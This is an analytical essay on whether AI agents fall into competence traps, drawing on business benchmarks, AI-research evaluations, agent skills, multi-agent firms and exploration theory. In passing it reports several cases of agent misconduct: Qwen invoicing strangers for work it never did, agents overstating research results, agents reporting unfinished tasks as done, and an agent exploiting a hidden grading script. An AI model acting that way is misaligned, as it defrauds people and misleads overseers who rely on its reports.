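GPT-6.2 Astra won without selling anything. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, a conclusion Andon Labs thought was based more on pessimism than on data. Astra was more or less right for a 77-hour contest, since few new businesses make a profit in three days. Over a year, the same caution could be costly. Claude's 11 sales at least gave it some evidence about what people would buy, while Astra learned little that could have corrected its pessimism.

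This is nearly the opposite of overreach, and it isn't strategic inertia. The strangest behaviour in Bottleneck Labs' test came after email providers blocked Qwen 3.8's sales messages. Qwen dropped that method and started sending strangers invoices for work it hadn't done, for more than $12,000 in total. (The researchers voided the invoices.) This wasn't inertia either, because Qwen changed its strategy quickly, though the new one was fraudulent.

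### Research without an answer key

A research project is broad in a different way, because the agent has to decide which questions and experiments are worth its time. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a new way of training AI, and compared their ideas with a recent human method that the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that made their results sound better than they were, much as coding agents overrate their finished programs.

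Two newer models did better but didn't match the human method. Their training data had covered that method, so their results combine invention with recall.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering by themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two projects are a very small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question may be reluctant to accept a different answer. Still, being able to run experiments was not enough for the agents to produce research that these experts would accept.

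Other measurements suggest much faster progress. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model succeeds at half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reports that this "time horizon" doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. In March 2025 it was around an hour. The best public models now reach 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. METR also finds that models are getting better at work that is hard to score.

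Both sets of results can be true, because most of METR's tasks involve software and tell the agent what to achieve. A model can have much more practice at writing a program to a clear specification than at finding out that a research idea isn't worth pursuing, even if each would take a person 27 hours.

A 50% success rate is also low for one stage of a long plan. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work and completes half of its 27-hour tasks. It would complete a 270-hour project only about once in 1,000 attempts (0.5¹⁰). This estimate is too pessimistic for an agent that can notice and repair its mistakes, and the time horizon is growing fast. But it shows why an agent could do impressive work for a day and still fail at a goal that takes months.

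None of this research is evidence of a competence trap. Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues didn't compare the agents with copies that had been less successful at programming, so the agents may just have had too little practice at judging ideas. METR found that models are improving at hard-to-score work, which is a reason to expect further training to provide at least some of the missing judgement.

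### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An agent that clings to an old method should keep making the same mistake. An agent that fails in a different way each time probably has some other problem. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models' errors are by giving them the same questions at least 30 times. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

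Bias is the difference between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how far its answers scatter around their own average. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always outputs 13 has a squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but its average answer is correct, so all the error is variance. Averaging many answers would correct the second model's error but not the first's.

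Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1. They used versions of the formula suited to multiple-choice questions and code, and tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family.

Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Such questions tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had much higher incoherence than the shorter half, but about the same accuracy. However, giving models a larger reasoning budget reduced incoherence, though this effect was smaller. An attempt may run long because the model's reasoning has already become erratic.

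Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and on easy questions their remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, although this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate each step of a simple optimizer searching for the lowest point on a curved surface. As the networks grew, variance came to make up most of their error. The researchers conclude that scale alone is unlikely to make models coherent, and that very capable AI may fail in ways that look more like industrial accidents than steady pursuit of the wrong goal.

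Incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can rise even when variance falls. If a larger model reduces squared bias from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, its incoherence rises from 40% to 67%, although it is both more accurate and less erratic. All the models tested are now old, and most of the questions have one correct answer. The method can't easily be applied to a business, because no particular profit is the correct one.

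These results make it less likely that rigid attachment to one method causes most failures on long tasks. A model that fails a question and then gets it right on the next attempt has the necessary skill but uses it unreliably. But consistent failure wouldn't prove rigid attachment, because a model that never learned the skill may also fail the same way every time.

Differences between runs can also hide a trap common to all of them. Suppose ten copies of an agent each start a company, and by chance five sell to schools and five to hospitals. Each copy does well for a while, then refuses to change when its market declines. An observer comparing the runs would see two kinds of failure, although all ten copies made the same mistake of staying with what first worked.

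### Giving the same agent different luck

CEO-Bench would be a good place to look for such a trap. At the start of each simulated week, the software clears the record of the agent's earlier actions and leaves it only its instructions and a file of its own notes. Past success can therefore affect the agent only through those notes and the state of the company, and researchers can change both.

Researchers could start many copies of one model in the same market and give half of them low computing costs for the first 200 days and the other half high ones. The copies would be equally skilled, but the same decisions would earn large profits for those with low costs and small profits for those with high costs. On day 200, the researchers would give every company identical costs, cash, customers and products, but let each agent keep its own notes.

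At that point the market changes for half of each group. The customers who used to pay best become unwilling to pay much, and a group that the agent can find through market research becomes more profitable. The researchers record how much each company earns from day 200 onwards and how soon it sells to the new group. The results might look like this, in millions of dollars:

| Start | Market stays the same | Market changes |
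|---|---|---|
| Lucky | 6 | 1 |
| Unlucky | 5 | 3 |

Here the lucky agents do slightly better if the market stays the same and much worse if it changes, so their early success caused part of the failure. If both groups earned 1 after the change, the better explanation would be that the model adapts poorly whatever its history. The lucky agents might also do worse because they had explored less and knew less about other customers, which would still be a competency trap.

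This version removes the lucky agents' extra cash, so it can't test whether a reserve of money made Opus 4.8 passive. To test that, the researchers could save a snapshot of its company just before it stopped investing, then run two copies, one with most of its cash removed. If the poorer copy earned more over the remaining days, the money was part of the problem. They could also swap the notes of rich and poor companies to see whether the agent responds to its bank balance or to what it has written about its past.

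Three runs per group would be far too few. If a bankruptcy counts as zero, GPT-5.6 Sol's three results have a standard deviation of about $6.5 million. Detecting an average difference of $2 million with 80% probability would take about 170 runs in each group. Its best run cost $153, and at that price four groups would cost about $104,000. Starting every run from the same saved company should reduce the variation, and therefore the cost.

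Both groups would still start with the habits the model learned in training. To test the effect of those habits, a developer could train one copy of a model on vending businesses where protecting cash earns a high reward, and train another for just as long on similar businesses where protecting cash earns little. Both copies would then run the software company. If the first copy hoarded its money and finished with less than the second, its success with vending machines would have made it worse at running the larger business.

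## Which causes of organizational rigidity would AI agents share?

Firms fail to change for many reasons, and some depend on people, departments or customers that an AI agent may not have. If office politics caused most rigidity, an agent working alone would largely escape it. The table lists eight causes from the research on firms and shows whether a single agent, meaning one model with its tools and notes, has the feature each one requires.

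| Cause | What produces it in a firm | Does a single AI agent have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal politics | Staff whose jobs and standing depend on the old method | No, though a team of agents might |
| Fear of undercutting its own products | Income that a new product would take away | Yes, if it owns a business |
| Dependence on existing customers | Customers whose money decides which projects go ahead | Yes, if it needs their money or permission |
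| Specialized assets | Machines and contracts that are worth little in other uses | Yes for its property, hardly for its software |
| Values and identity | Shared beliefs about whose knowledge counts and what the firm is for | Partly, through training and instructions |
| Selection for reliability | Customers and investors who leave inconsistent firms | Yes, because developers and users choose between models |
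| Communication channels | Meetings and filters that fit the old product | Partly, through its notes and its habits of looking things up |
| Learning from its own success | Good results that strengthen a routine | Yes |

### Causes that depend on the agent's position

The trading system has no internal politics to keep it trading, because nobody inside it loses a salary if it stops. It shares the fear of undercutting one's own products only partly. In a firm, the manager of the old product may fight the new one to protect a bonus. A single agent can compare its total earnings with and without the new product, but lost sales of the old product are still a real cost and sometimes a good reason to wait.

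AI agents could share an organization's dependence on customers and investors, since it has little to do with how an agent thinks. If the trading system builds its factory with money from investors who joined for trading profits, they may leave when it starts buying coating machines. Its operator can also refuse a purchase or switch the system off. A cleverer agent might be more persuasive, but it would still need the investors' money and the operator's permission.

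A battery plant is just as specialized when an AI owns it, but the agent's software is much more flexible, since the processors that run a trading model can later run a different model.

An organization's values have a rough equivalent in what an agent has learned to treat as good evidence. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), by Gal Bakal of Yahoo, gives a small example. Yahoo gave its engineers' coding assistant a library of company procedures, but some engineers reported that the assistant searched the company's general search engine first, even when the library had the answer. A developer can correct a preference like this with an instruction or some retraining, far more quickly than a firm can change its culture.

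AI models are selected for reliability much as firms are. Developers release the models that pass their tests, and customers keep the agents that do the job the same way every day. A firm gets this consistency from a fixed structure. An agent could get it by checking the current rules before each job, or by repeating what it did last time. Both approaches score equally well until the rules change, so tests with fixed rules can't select for agents that check.

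### An agent that stops looking things up

Henderson and Clark's engineers stopped asking how the parts of a machine fitted together because they thought they knew. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in AI agents. They built a simple calendar, task list and mail program, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the field for people invited to an event is called "attendees" in one version of the calendar and "guests" in the other.

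An agent first completed a task on one version, then got a similar task on either the same version or the other one. When the version changed, nobody told it. Other agents did only the second task. The table shows how often six models succeeded at the second task.

| Documentation | No experience | Experience with the current version | Experience with the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |
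| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

The experienced agents copied their earlier command, and did so about half the time even when the tool description in front of them listed the new field. When only the documentation gave the field names, every inexperienced agent searched it first, but at most 6% of experienced agents did. One experienced agent remarked that it could search again but already knew the format.

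This meets the test for a competence trap because the same model does better after a change if it has no earlier success to draw on. The damage also grew with the number of earlier tasks. The experiment doesn't show whether the agents copied the command because it had worked or just because it was in view. The six models didn't include the strongest from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which may check more often.

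### What an agent can do that a firm can't

People can copy an AI agent, restore an earlier version, retrain it, use it to test many options in parallel, or have it pass work to a specialist model. Firms can do some of these things, but slowly and at great expense. An agent can benefit from them within hours, but only if somebody notices that the old method is failing.

That signal is often missing. The programs that Xu and colleagues built silently accepted outdated commands, and in 347 of the 348 runs that failed with complete documentation, the agent reported that the task was done. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) points out that an earlier benchmark gave agents a description of each change, so they didn't have to detect it. Announcing an update barely helped Xu and colleagues' agents. Telling them to read the documentation helped only when the instruction was next to the request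 and the documentation contained the answer. Checking the stored result after each command worked, but it more than doubled the calls to the model. It would also be much harder in a factory, where the result of a decision may take a year to appear.

**Copying** requires access to the model's parameters and enough computing power to run the copies. Copies made today have today's habits, so ten copies of the trading system would all treat suppliers badly. Their agreement is also weak evidence that they are right. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) simulates an agent whose work is reviewed by three others. Each agent is right 90% of the time on its own. If the reviewers never adopt the first agent's answer, the majority is wrong 3.5% of the time. If each adopts it 80% of the time, the error rate rises to 9.6%, while the share of unanimous approvals rises from 69% to 91%. Copies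 are more useful for escaping a trap if they start from different points in the agent's history.

**Returning to an earlier version** requires a saved copy and some idea of when the trouble began. It also throws away whatever the agent has learned since. Another of Wang's simulations shows what is at stake. A team chooses between ways of working for 48 rounds and tests all of them in every round. A general method has an error rate of 16%. A specialized method has an error rate of 27% for the first 24 rounds and 8% after that. If the team averages all its evidence, the specialized method looks better after *m* further rounds only when

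(24 × 27 + 8*m*) / (24 + *m*) < 16

which requires *m* to be more than 33. Only 24 rounds remain, so the team doesn't switch in time. A team that remembers only the current round and the eight before it should switch in the sixth round after the change.

The team that kept everything earned an average of 0.480 per task, compared with 0.576 for the team with the shorter memory and 0.583 for one that started afresh in every round. But when the methods never changed, starting afresh earned only 0.452, while keeping everything still earned 0.480. The value of forgetting therefore depends on how often the world changes. More testing wouldn't have helped the team that kept everything, because it already had the new evidence and gave the old evidence too much weight.

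Deleting a bad lesson from an agent's notes may not get rid of it either. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an agent acts on a faulty rule, stores a record of what it did, and later draws the same rule from that record. The paper reports links between earlier and later rules that fit this account but don't prove it. Its remedy is to keep the records, write fresh guidance for each task and discard that guidance afterwards. On a set of simulated science tasks, one model succeeded 53% of the time with this method and 34% when it kept its rules. The method didn't do better in every comparison, and because the records remain, a mistake can still come back.

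**Retraining** requires access to the model's parameters and practice with useful feedback. An agent that rents its model over the internet can't access the parameters and has no right to change them, so usually only the developer can use this remedy. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) adds that tools and company conventions change faster than developers retrain models. Practice material for running a business is also scarce, because firms keep their records private. Google won an auction for the internal data of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, including employees' emails, with an offer of $10 million. Even such an archive contains only the decisions the company made, so a model can't learn from it what a different decision would have led to.

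**Testing options in parallel** requires a situation that researchers can duplicate. They can start many copies of a program or a simulated company from the same saved state, but they can't duplicate a town council's vote on a permit. The benefits of testing also have to outweigh the resources it uses. In one setting that Wang simulated, a team that kept spending resources to compare ways of reviewing its work cut its error rate from 3.5% to 1.8%, but it earned slightly less per task (0.861) than a team that kept to one sensible arrangement (0.871).

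**Handing work to a specialist** is probably the simplest way for an agent to get around a missing skill, and it could spare the agent from changing its own habits. But a suitable specialist has to exist, and the agent needs the authority to use it and a way to judge its work. The agent also has to recognize that it needs help, which an overconfident agent may not do.

### When agents store what worked

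Developers increasingly let agents save written lessons from their work, because a model otherwise retains nothing about how it solved a problem once the session ends. These lessons are commonly stored as skills, which are files of instructions that an agent loads when they seem relevant to a task. Skills are routines in Levitt and March's sense, with the same advantages and dangers.

In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a model write skills from its own earlier attempts at command-line tasks. Without any skill, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 59% of the time on one test. Skills written from five successful attempts raised this to 75%, while skills written from five failures lowered it to 52%. Examining individual runs, the researchers found that skills helped mostly by keeping the agent to a reliable procedure, and seldom by supplying a missing fact. Keeping the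 agent to a procedure does harm when the procedure doesn't suit the task.

*Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for such harm that ran the same task with a skill, without it, or with a similar one. The search found 125 cases in which a skill caused Claude Opus 4.6 to fail and 182 in which the model succeeded but used much more time or computing. Few of the harmful skills were irrelevant. In 86 of the failures, a skill that seemed to fit led the agent to mishandle or omit a requirement of the task. In 67 of the inefficient successes, the agent did too much checking. Dong and colleagues were searching for failures, so these counts don't measure how often skills do harm.

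People who design these systems know about the risk. Bakal writes that stored procedures are a form of exploitation, and that an organization with procedures for nearly everything may fall into the competency trap March described. He expects three things to counter this: an agent without a stored procedure falls back on its own reasoning, agents get more freedom on low-risk tasks, and engineers keep adding new procedures. The first safeguard weakens as the library grows, because fewer tasks lack a procedure. Yahoo has good reason to keep growing the library, since engineers who used it estimated that it saved them 2.6 hours a week. Some of them were also running month-old versions, where an outdated procedure is worded as confidently as a current one.

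An agent could check each procedure before using it, but *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found almost no system that does. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls version checks on stored tool commands essential but rare. *SkillOps* (2026) calls the resulting build-up of outdated and duplicate procedures "skill technical debt". An agent can repair a single failed task but leave the faulty procedure in its library, where it can be used again.

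Stored experience can also spread from one model to another, more easily than most firms can pass on expertise. In *Forage V2* (2026), Huaqing Xie had Claude Opus compile lists of Nvidia's desktop graphics cards over six runs and write down what it learned. The weaker Claude Sonnet then did the same job with and without these notes. With the notes, it found 99% of the cards on average, up from 93%, and its cost per run fell from $9.40 to $5.13.

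But each run also had to decide how many cards existed. Opus had settled on totals between 265 and 303, while the last three Sonnet runs with notes all settled on 266. Xie takes this as a sign that the notes improved Sonnet's judgement, but there is no agreed true total to check against, so the notes may equally have stopped it from looking further. In an earlier experiment, an agent found the hidden script that graded its work. Its trick for passing entered the notes as a legitimate lesson, and later runs inherited it. Xie proposes adding instructions to the notes to explore beyond what is known, and restarting an agent from a different part of the notes when its knowledge seems to be holding it back.

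### Teams of agents

A goal as large as running a factory and winning a town's support would probably take many agents, even if they were all copies of one model. *MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online shop run by such a team, using GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had a permanent role, such as chief executive, supply lead or quality engineer. They all saw the same business data but could propose different actions, and the chief executive had to approve every decision.

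Divided authority created work immediately. The quality engineer could detect a faulty batch, but only the supply lead could stop its sale, so the two exchanged about 1,300 requests and replies over the runs. Only 11% of the agents' work came from their own plans for the week. The rest was unfinished tasks or requests from colleagues.

Sometimes this communication helped. In one run, the supply lead noticed that six products were in stock but off sale and told the demand lead, who had the authority to relist them but had been busy with other things. In another case, the supply lead asked the demand lead to pause 19 listings that had sold out. The demand lead sent detailed replies full of data and marked the task as complete without pausing any of the listings. Zeng and colleagues call this evasive organizational behaviour. It could be the same fault that Xu and colleagues found in agents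 working alone, which also reported unfinished tasks as done, even though it looks like office politics.

The researchers also gave the company ten kinds of problem, such as a supplier shipping defective goods, and ran each twice. The agents proposed and approved the right response in 11 of the 20 runs and part of it in another four.

Would such a company keep exploring a market that paid badly at first? In the simulation, new products rank low in search results because they have no sales history. Advertising can build that history but loses money at first. Zeng and colleagues ran the company twice from the same starting point, for 26 weeks each time. In one run, they told the chief executive and the advertising and finance leads to accept short-term losses on advertising to learn about the market and build future sales.

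| Over 26 weeks | With long-term guidance | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on advertising | about $1,700 | about $50 |
| Revenue | about $31,000 | under $200 |
| Gross profit after advertising | $1,913 | −$7 |

The profit figures leave out refunds, written-off stock and overheads. The unguided company behaved like the short-sighted learner that gives up on a new method after its first poor results. It wasn't in a competence trap, because it was new and had no past success to hold it back. The guidance clearly kept the other company exploring, but this was a single pair of runs, and whoever wrote the guidance had to know that patience would be profitable. In a market where advertising never paid off, following the same instruction would have wasted money.

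The approval process may also discourage exploration. The chief executive rejected 25% of proposals on advertising and pricing and 29% of those on stock and logistics, but only 13% of those on quality problems. Nobody had told it to be stricter about spending. Some of those rejections were probably right, but exploration usually costs money before it earns any, so an approver wary of spending will tend to block it.

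### What developers choose to practise

*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) calls what the MiniCorp agents struggled with organizational difficulty, which comes from having to get information, a clear objective and the authority to act from other people. Technical difficulty is how hard the task is once a worker has all three. After a merger, for example, working out an employee's official start date may take simple arithmetic, but the facts could be spread across a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant and former staff, and these sources may contradict one another.

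AI developers rarely measure how agents handle the difficulties of working in an organization. Barres and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to examine the papers behind 522 prominent benchmarks for six organizational features, such as divided authority, conflicting interests and conditions that change during the work. According to the papers, only 118 of the benchmarks (23%) include any of these features, and 81 (16%) measure performance on one separately. In *Vending-Bench 2*, for example, the agent has no colleagues, managers or approvals. A high score on most of these tests is therefore weak evidence that an agent could work through a large organization, whether of people or of other agents. Barres and colleagues expect teams of very capable agents to face the same problems, and faster work could make coordination harder.

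The companies that train and sell AI are organizations too, with customers, products and records of success. Barres and colleagues note that once a benchmark exists, AI companies can prioritize improving on it. Programming is easy to check and customers pay for it, so a developer has good reasons to give its models more practice at it. Seagate had equally good reasons to build larger drives for its desktop customers. A model could then remain unpractised at factory work because its developer's programming tools sell so well, and this gap would result from the developer's success as much as the model's.

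These incentives can change. One of the 49 prominent benchmarks published before 2023 claimed an organizational feature, compared with 42 of 129 from 2026, although part of the rise comes from which benchmarks the main public indices list. Customers also want agents that can run whole departments, which gives developers a reason to train for that work. To test whether success is slowing developers down, a researcher could compare those that earn most of their money from programming tools with those that don't, and see which group puts a larger share of its training into other kinds of work.

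## Could an optimizer that foresees the trap avoid it?

An AI agent can recover from a competence trap by retraining or by returning to an earlier copy, but only after somebody notices that its old method is failing. A good enough planner might act before the failure by reading the research on competence traps, listing the skills its goal requires and practising the ones it lacks.

A planner that knows about competence traps would arguably escape them, because it would explore on purpose even when its old method is doing well. A large goal gives it a reason to acquire whatever skills the goal requires, and it can accept a short-term loss to learn something useful. Every step of this argument depends on the planner having roughly accurate beliefs about things it hasn't yet tried.

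### Reasons to learn new skills

Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argued that agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, better technology and better reasoning, so a capable agent would tend to seek these. The same argument applies to skills the agent lacks. The trading system would benefit from learning to run a factory whether it wants the batteries or only the profit.

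Larger goals make the reason stronger. A skill that adds $1 million to the profit of one factory is worth about $50 million to an agent that plans to run fifty.

But the agent also has to know that it lacks the skill. Kasper's engineers had strong reason to learn how to build a proximity aligner, but they didn't, because they thought they already knew how. Suppose success with the factory is worth 100, the trading system's true chance of success is 20%, and practice would raise it to 90%. The practice is then worth 70. If the system believes its chance is already 95%, it will value the practice at no more than 5 and turn down a course that costs 10. A strong reason to learn therefore has little effect on an overconfident agent, and the AI models that researchers have tested were mostly overconfident about their own work.

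### The value of finding out

A planner can calculate how much it should pay to test a method before choosing. The value of information is

(expected payoff if it learns the answer first) − (expected payoff of the best choice now)

Suppose the trading system's usual way of treating suppliers pays 50, and it estimates that long contracts are equally likely to pay 75 or 15, an average of 45. If it has to choose now, it should keep its usual way. If a trial could first reveal which payoff is correct, the system would get 75 half the time and fall back on 50 the other half, for an average of 62.5. The trial is worth up to 12.5, even though long contracts look worse on average. If the two possible payoffs were 48 and 42, the trial would be worth nothing, because neither result would change the decision.

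In *Microfoundations of Low-Frequency High-Impact Decisions*, Gambardella, Camuffo and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a firm's rare, high-stakes choices. In their model, a firm benefits from comparing several theories about what will work. If the theories are reliable, the firm should skip the experiments and act on the most plausible one. Otherwise it should experiment with the less reliable theories, because it will learn more from them.

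A planner has an advantage over a learner that follows its past results. The hot stove effect makes such a learner avoid options with uncertain payoffs, while a planner may test an option because its payoff is uncertain. A planner can also accept poor early results from an unpractised method for the sake of better results later, which gets it past the first trials of method B in the two-method example.

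But the calculation is only as accurate as the system's beliefs. If the system has concluded from a million profitable trades that long contracts never pay more than 48, it will correctly calculate from that belief that the trial is worth nothing, and it will carry on as before, just as a short-sighted learner would.

### Searching with a rough map

An agent with a new goal usually must make many choices at once, and the best option for each depends on the others. Levinthal (1997), in *Adaptation on rugged landscapes*, represents the possible combinations of choices as a landscape in which height stands for performance. When the choices interact, the landscape has many peaks, and the peak an organization reaches depends on where it started.

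Suppose the trading system has to make four choices about its factory. It can use short or long supplier contracts, temporary or permanent staff, one-off sales or standing orders, and rented or owned machines. The long-term options work well together and badly in a mixture, so the payoff depends on how many of them it picks:

| Long-term options | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 60 | 45 | 40 | 55 | 100 |

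An agent that makes random changes one at a time and keeps any that help will end at either 60 or 100. If it starts from a random combination, both outcomes are equally likely, so the average is 80. The trading system instead starts with four short-term options because those are what it has learned. Changing any one of them makes things worse, so it stays at 60.

Now suppose the system has a rough map that covers only contracts and staff and shows the average payoff over all settings of the other two choices. The average is 47.5 for short contracts with temporary staff, 45 for a mixture, and 62.5 for long contracts with permanent staff. The plans behind the 62.5 have payoffs ranging from 40 to 100, but the map still points in the right direction. The system switches both choices to long-term, leaves them there and settles the other two by trial. Its payoff drops from 60 to 40, then climbs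 to 55 and 100. The map also helps after the first move, because without it half of the improvements available at 40 would lead back towards 60.

A system with a wrong map does worse than one with no map. If its experience of trading leads it to rate short contracts and temporary staff highest, it will keep those two fixed and always finish at 60. Its experiments will also seem to confirm the map, because trying any long-term option on its own cuts the payoff to 45.

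Gavetti and Levinthal (2000), in *Looking forward and looking backward*, studied this combination of planning and trial and error in computer simulations. Their simulated decision-makers had a simple map of a landscape with many more dimensions. Even crude maps were a powerful guide at the start of a search and kept the later trial and error pointed in a useful direction. Switching to a different map could also help, by drawing attention to other parts of the problem. The drawback was that decision-makers lost the practical knowledge they had built up under the old map. (If the trading system had spent a year refining its dealings with short-term suppliers, most of that skill would be useless under long contracts.)

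Their model is less informative about how much harm a wrong map does. Csaszar and Levinthal (2016), in *Mental Representation and the Discovery of New Strategies*, point out that all of that model's maps were averages of the same landscape, so none was systematically better than another. Csaszar and Levinthal built a model in which managers look for better maps as well as better policies. A car maker whose map covers safety and mileage will build different cars from one whose map covers speed and style, and a business with 20 relevant dimensions has 190 possible maps of two dimensions each.

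In the short run, the simulated firms did best by improving their policies and leaving their map of the problem alone, regardless of how accurate it was. Over longer periods, they did better by dividing their effort between the two, and their results also varied less. In a stable environment, the exact division eventually stopped mattering, as long as a firm did some of both. An agent with a deadline therefore has a good reason not to question its map, and if the deadlines keep coming, it has a reason to keep putting off correcting a wrong one.

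It is also hard to tell a good map from a bad one. Csaszar and Levinthal note that a map's apparent quality depends on which policies a manager tried while using it. In the factory example, the right map first leads to a payoff of 40, so an agent that judged maps by early results would discard it. Csaszar and Levinthal also found conditions in which a more accurate map made performance worse. *A Contingency Theory of Representational Complexity in Organizations* finds that the right amount of detail depends on how complex and uncertain the environment is and on how well the firm already knows it.

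A large language model starts with much broader knowledge than Polaroid's managers had, because it has read about film, electronics, factories and town councils. That is probably the best reason to expect it to escape traps that caught firms. But it still has to consult what it knows, and Xu and colleagues' experienced calendar agents mostly didn't search documentation that would have corrected them.

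### Exploring on purpose

An agent can know about competence traps in general without knowing that it is in one, and even noticing a change may not be enough. Noticing the change made no clear difference to the strategies of the students Audia and colleagues studied. Warnings have helped some AI agents much more than others.

An agent could instead commit to a fixed amount of exploration. The manufacturer 3M lets its scientists spend 15% of their time on projects of their own choosing. *Acts of exploitation and perceptions of exploration* (2008) explains that these projects don't have to meet the performance standards of existing ones. The scientists are still trying to solve particular problems, rather than wandering at random or waiting for inspiration. An AI agent could reserve a share of its budget in the same way and judge the results by what it learned.

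This protects new methods from comparison with a well-practised old one, but the agent still has to choose which methods to test. Suppose it has 1,000 trials, reserves 15% of them for exploration, and needs nine trials to evaluate a method. It can test 16 methods. If one method in a hundred is better than the old one and the agent picks blindly, it has a 16% chance of finding the better method. If a rough map narrows the hundred to ten that include the better method, the agent can test all ten with 60 exploration trials left over.

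### Tests that can't be undone

So far, a failed test has lost the agent some time or money, but some tests can end the whole project. Suppose the trading system could offer the town council a deal. In a friendly world, the council accepts and the system earns 1 a month from then on. In a hostile world, the council bans it from the town and it earns 0 from then on. If the system never makes the offer, it earns 0.5 a month in either world. It can't tell which world it is in until it makes the offer.

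| | Friendly world | Hostile world |
|---|---|---|
| Never make the offer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Make the offer | 1 | 0 |
| Best possible result | 1 | 0.5 |

No policy is best in both worlds. An agent that makes the offer with probability *q* falls short of the best possible result by 0.5(1 − *q*) in the friendly world and by 0.5*q* in the hostile one. The two shortfalls add up to 0.5, so in at least one world the agent falls short by 0.25 or more. Greater intelligence wouldn't change this, because nothing the agent can observe beforehand distinguishes the worlds.

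Patience doesn't help either, because a longer future strengthens the case only for tests that can be undone. If a refusal cost only one month's income, an agent with 99 months ahead of it should make the offer whenever the chance of a friendly world is above 1%. If a refusal is permanent, the chance has to be above 50%, no matter how long the agent expects to operate.

In practice, an agent can often find a safer test. It could ask a councillor in private, study other towns, or try the deal first in a town it could do without. How much it learns depends on how similar the towns are, and it needs an accurate map to judge that too.

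### Too little exploration

Learning theorists have studied what happens when an agent can't rule out permanent losses. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) examines AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI assigns a starting probability (a "prior") to every world that a computer program could describe, updates these probabilities as evidence arrives, and takes whatever action has the highest expected reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but it plans perfectly given its beliefs, so if it can get stuck, better planning isn't a complete solution.

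Leike and Hutter prove that for any method a computer could carry out, and any small positive number ε, there is a prior under which AIXI will keep to that method as long as the method's expected reward stays above ε. They call such a prior dogmatic.

It gives a high probability to a world that behaves normally while the agent keeps to its method but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates. An agent that never deviates can't tell this world from the normal one, so experience never changes their relative probabilities, which stay at 1/(1 + ε) for the punishing world and ε/(1 + ε) for the normal one. With ε = 0.1, the agent is 91% sure that deviating would end all reward. Rewards can't exceed 1, so it expects at most 0.09 from deviating, and any method that yields more than 0.1 looks better.

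The method can be worse than random guessing. In one example, an agent has to predict a sequence of bits and keeps to a method that gets only a third of them right.

The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the agent has finitely many actions and observations, and that rewards in the far future count for less and less. It also allows any prior, including dogmatic ones that Leike and Hutter regard as unnatural, though nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural prior. The problem disappears if the agent can recover from every mistake and looks further and further ahead, at least in worlds whose full state it can observe.

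AIXI learns to accurately predict the results of the actions it takes, but not the results of actions it never takes. Such an agent could be perfectly calibrated about everything it does and still be badly wrong about the alternatives. Comparing forecasts with results would expose an agent that overreaches, but it wouldn't reveal these errors.

This resembles a competence trap in one respect, because the agent tries something else only when its method yields almost nothing, so a reasonably good method keeps it stuck. But the agent had its exaggerated fear of alternatives from the start. In a full competence trap, it would have to acquire that fear from a good record.

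### Too much exploration

The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore more. Theorists call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable world, its expected reward eventually approaches the best it could get from its current position. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) shows that an agent that looks only a limited distance ahead can achieve this, which Leike and Hutter had listed as impossible, citing earlier work. The paper's agent, Inq, is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more.

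This is a weaker guarantee against getting stuck on a worse method than it sounds, because it compares the agent's performance only with what the agent can still achieve. An agent that has ruined itself counts as optimal if nothing it could do would help.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning it can no longer do anything that carries a real risk of destroying it. They assume that no course of action in the true world leads to nearly the maximum reward forever.

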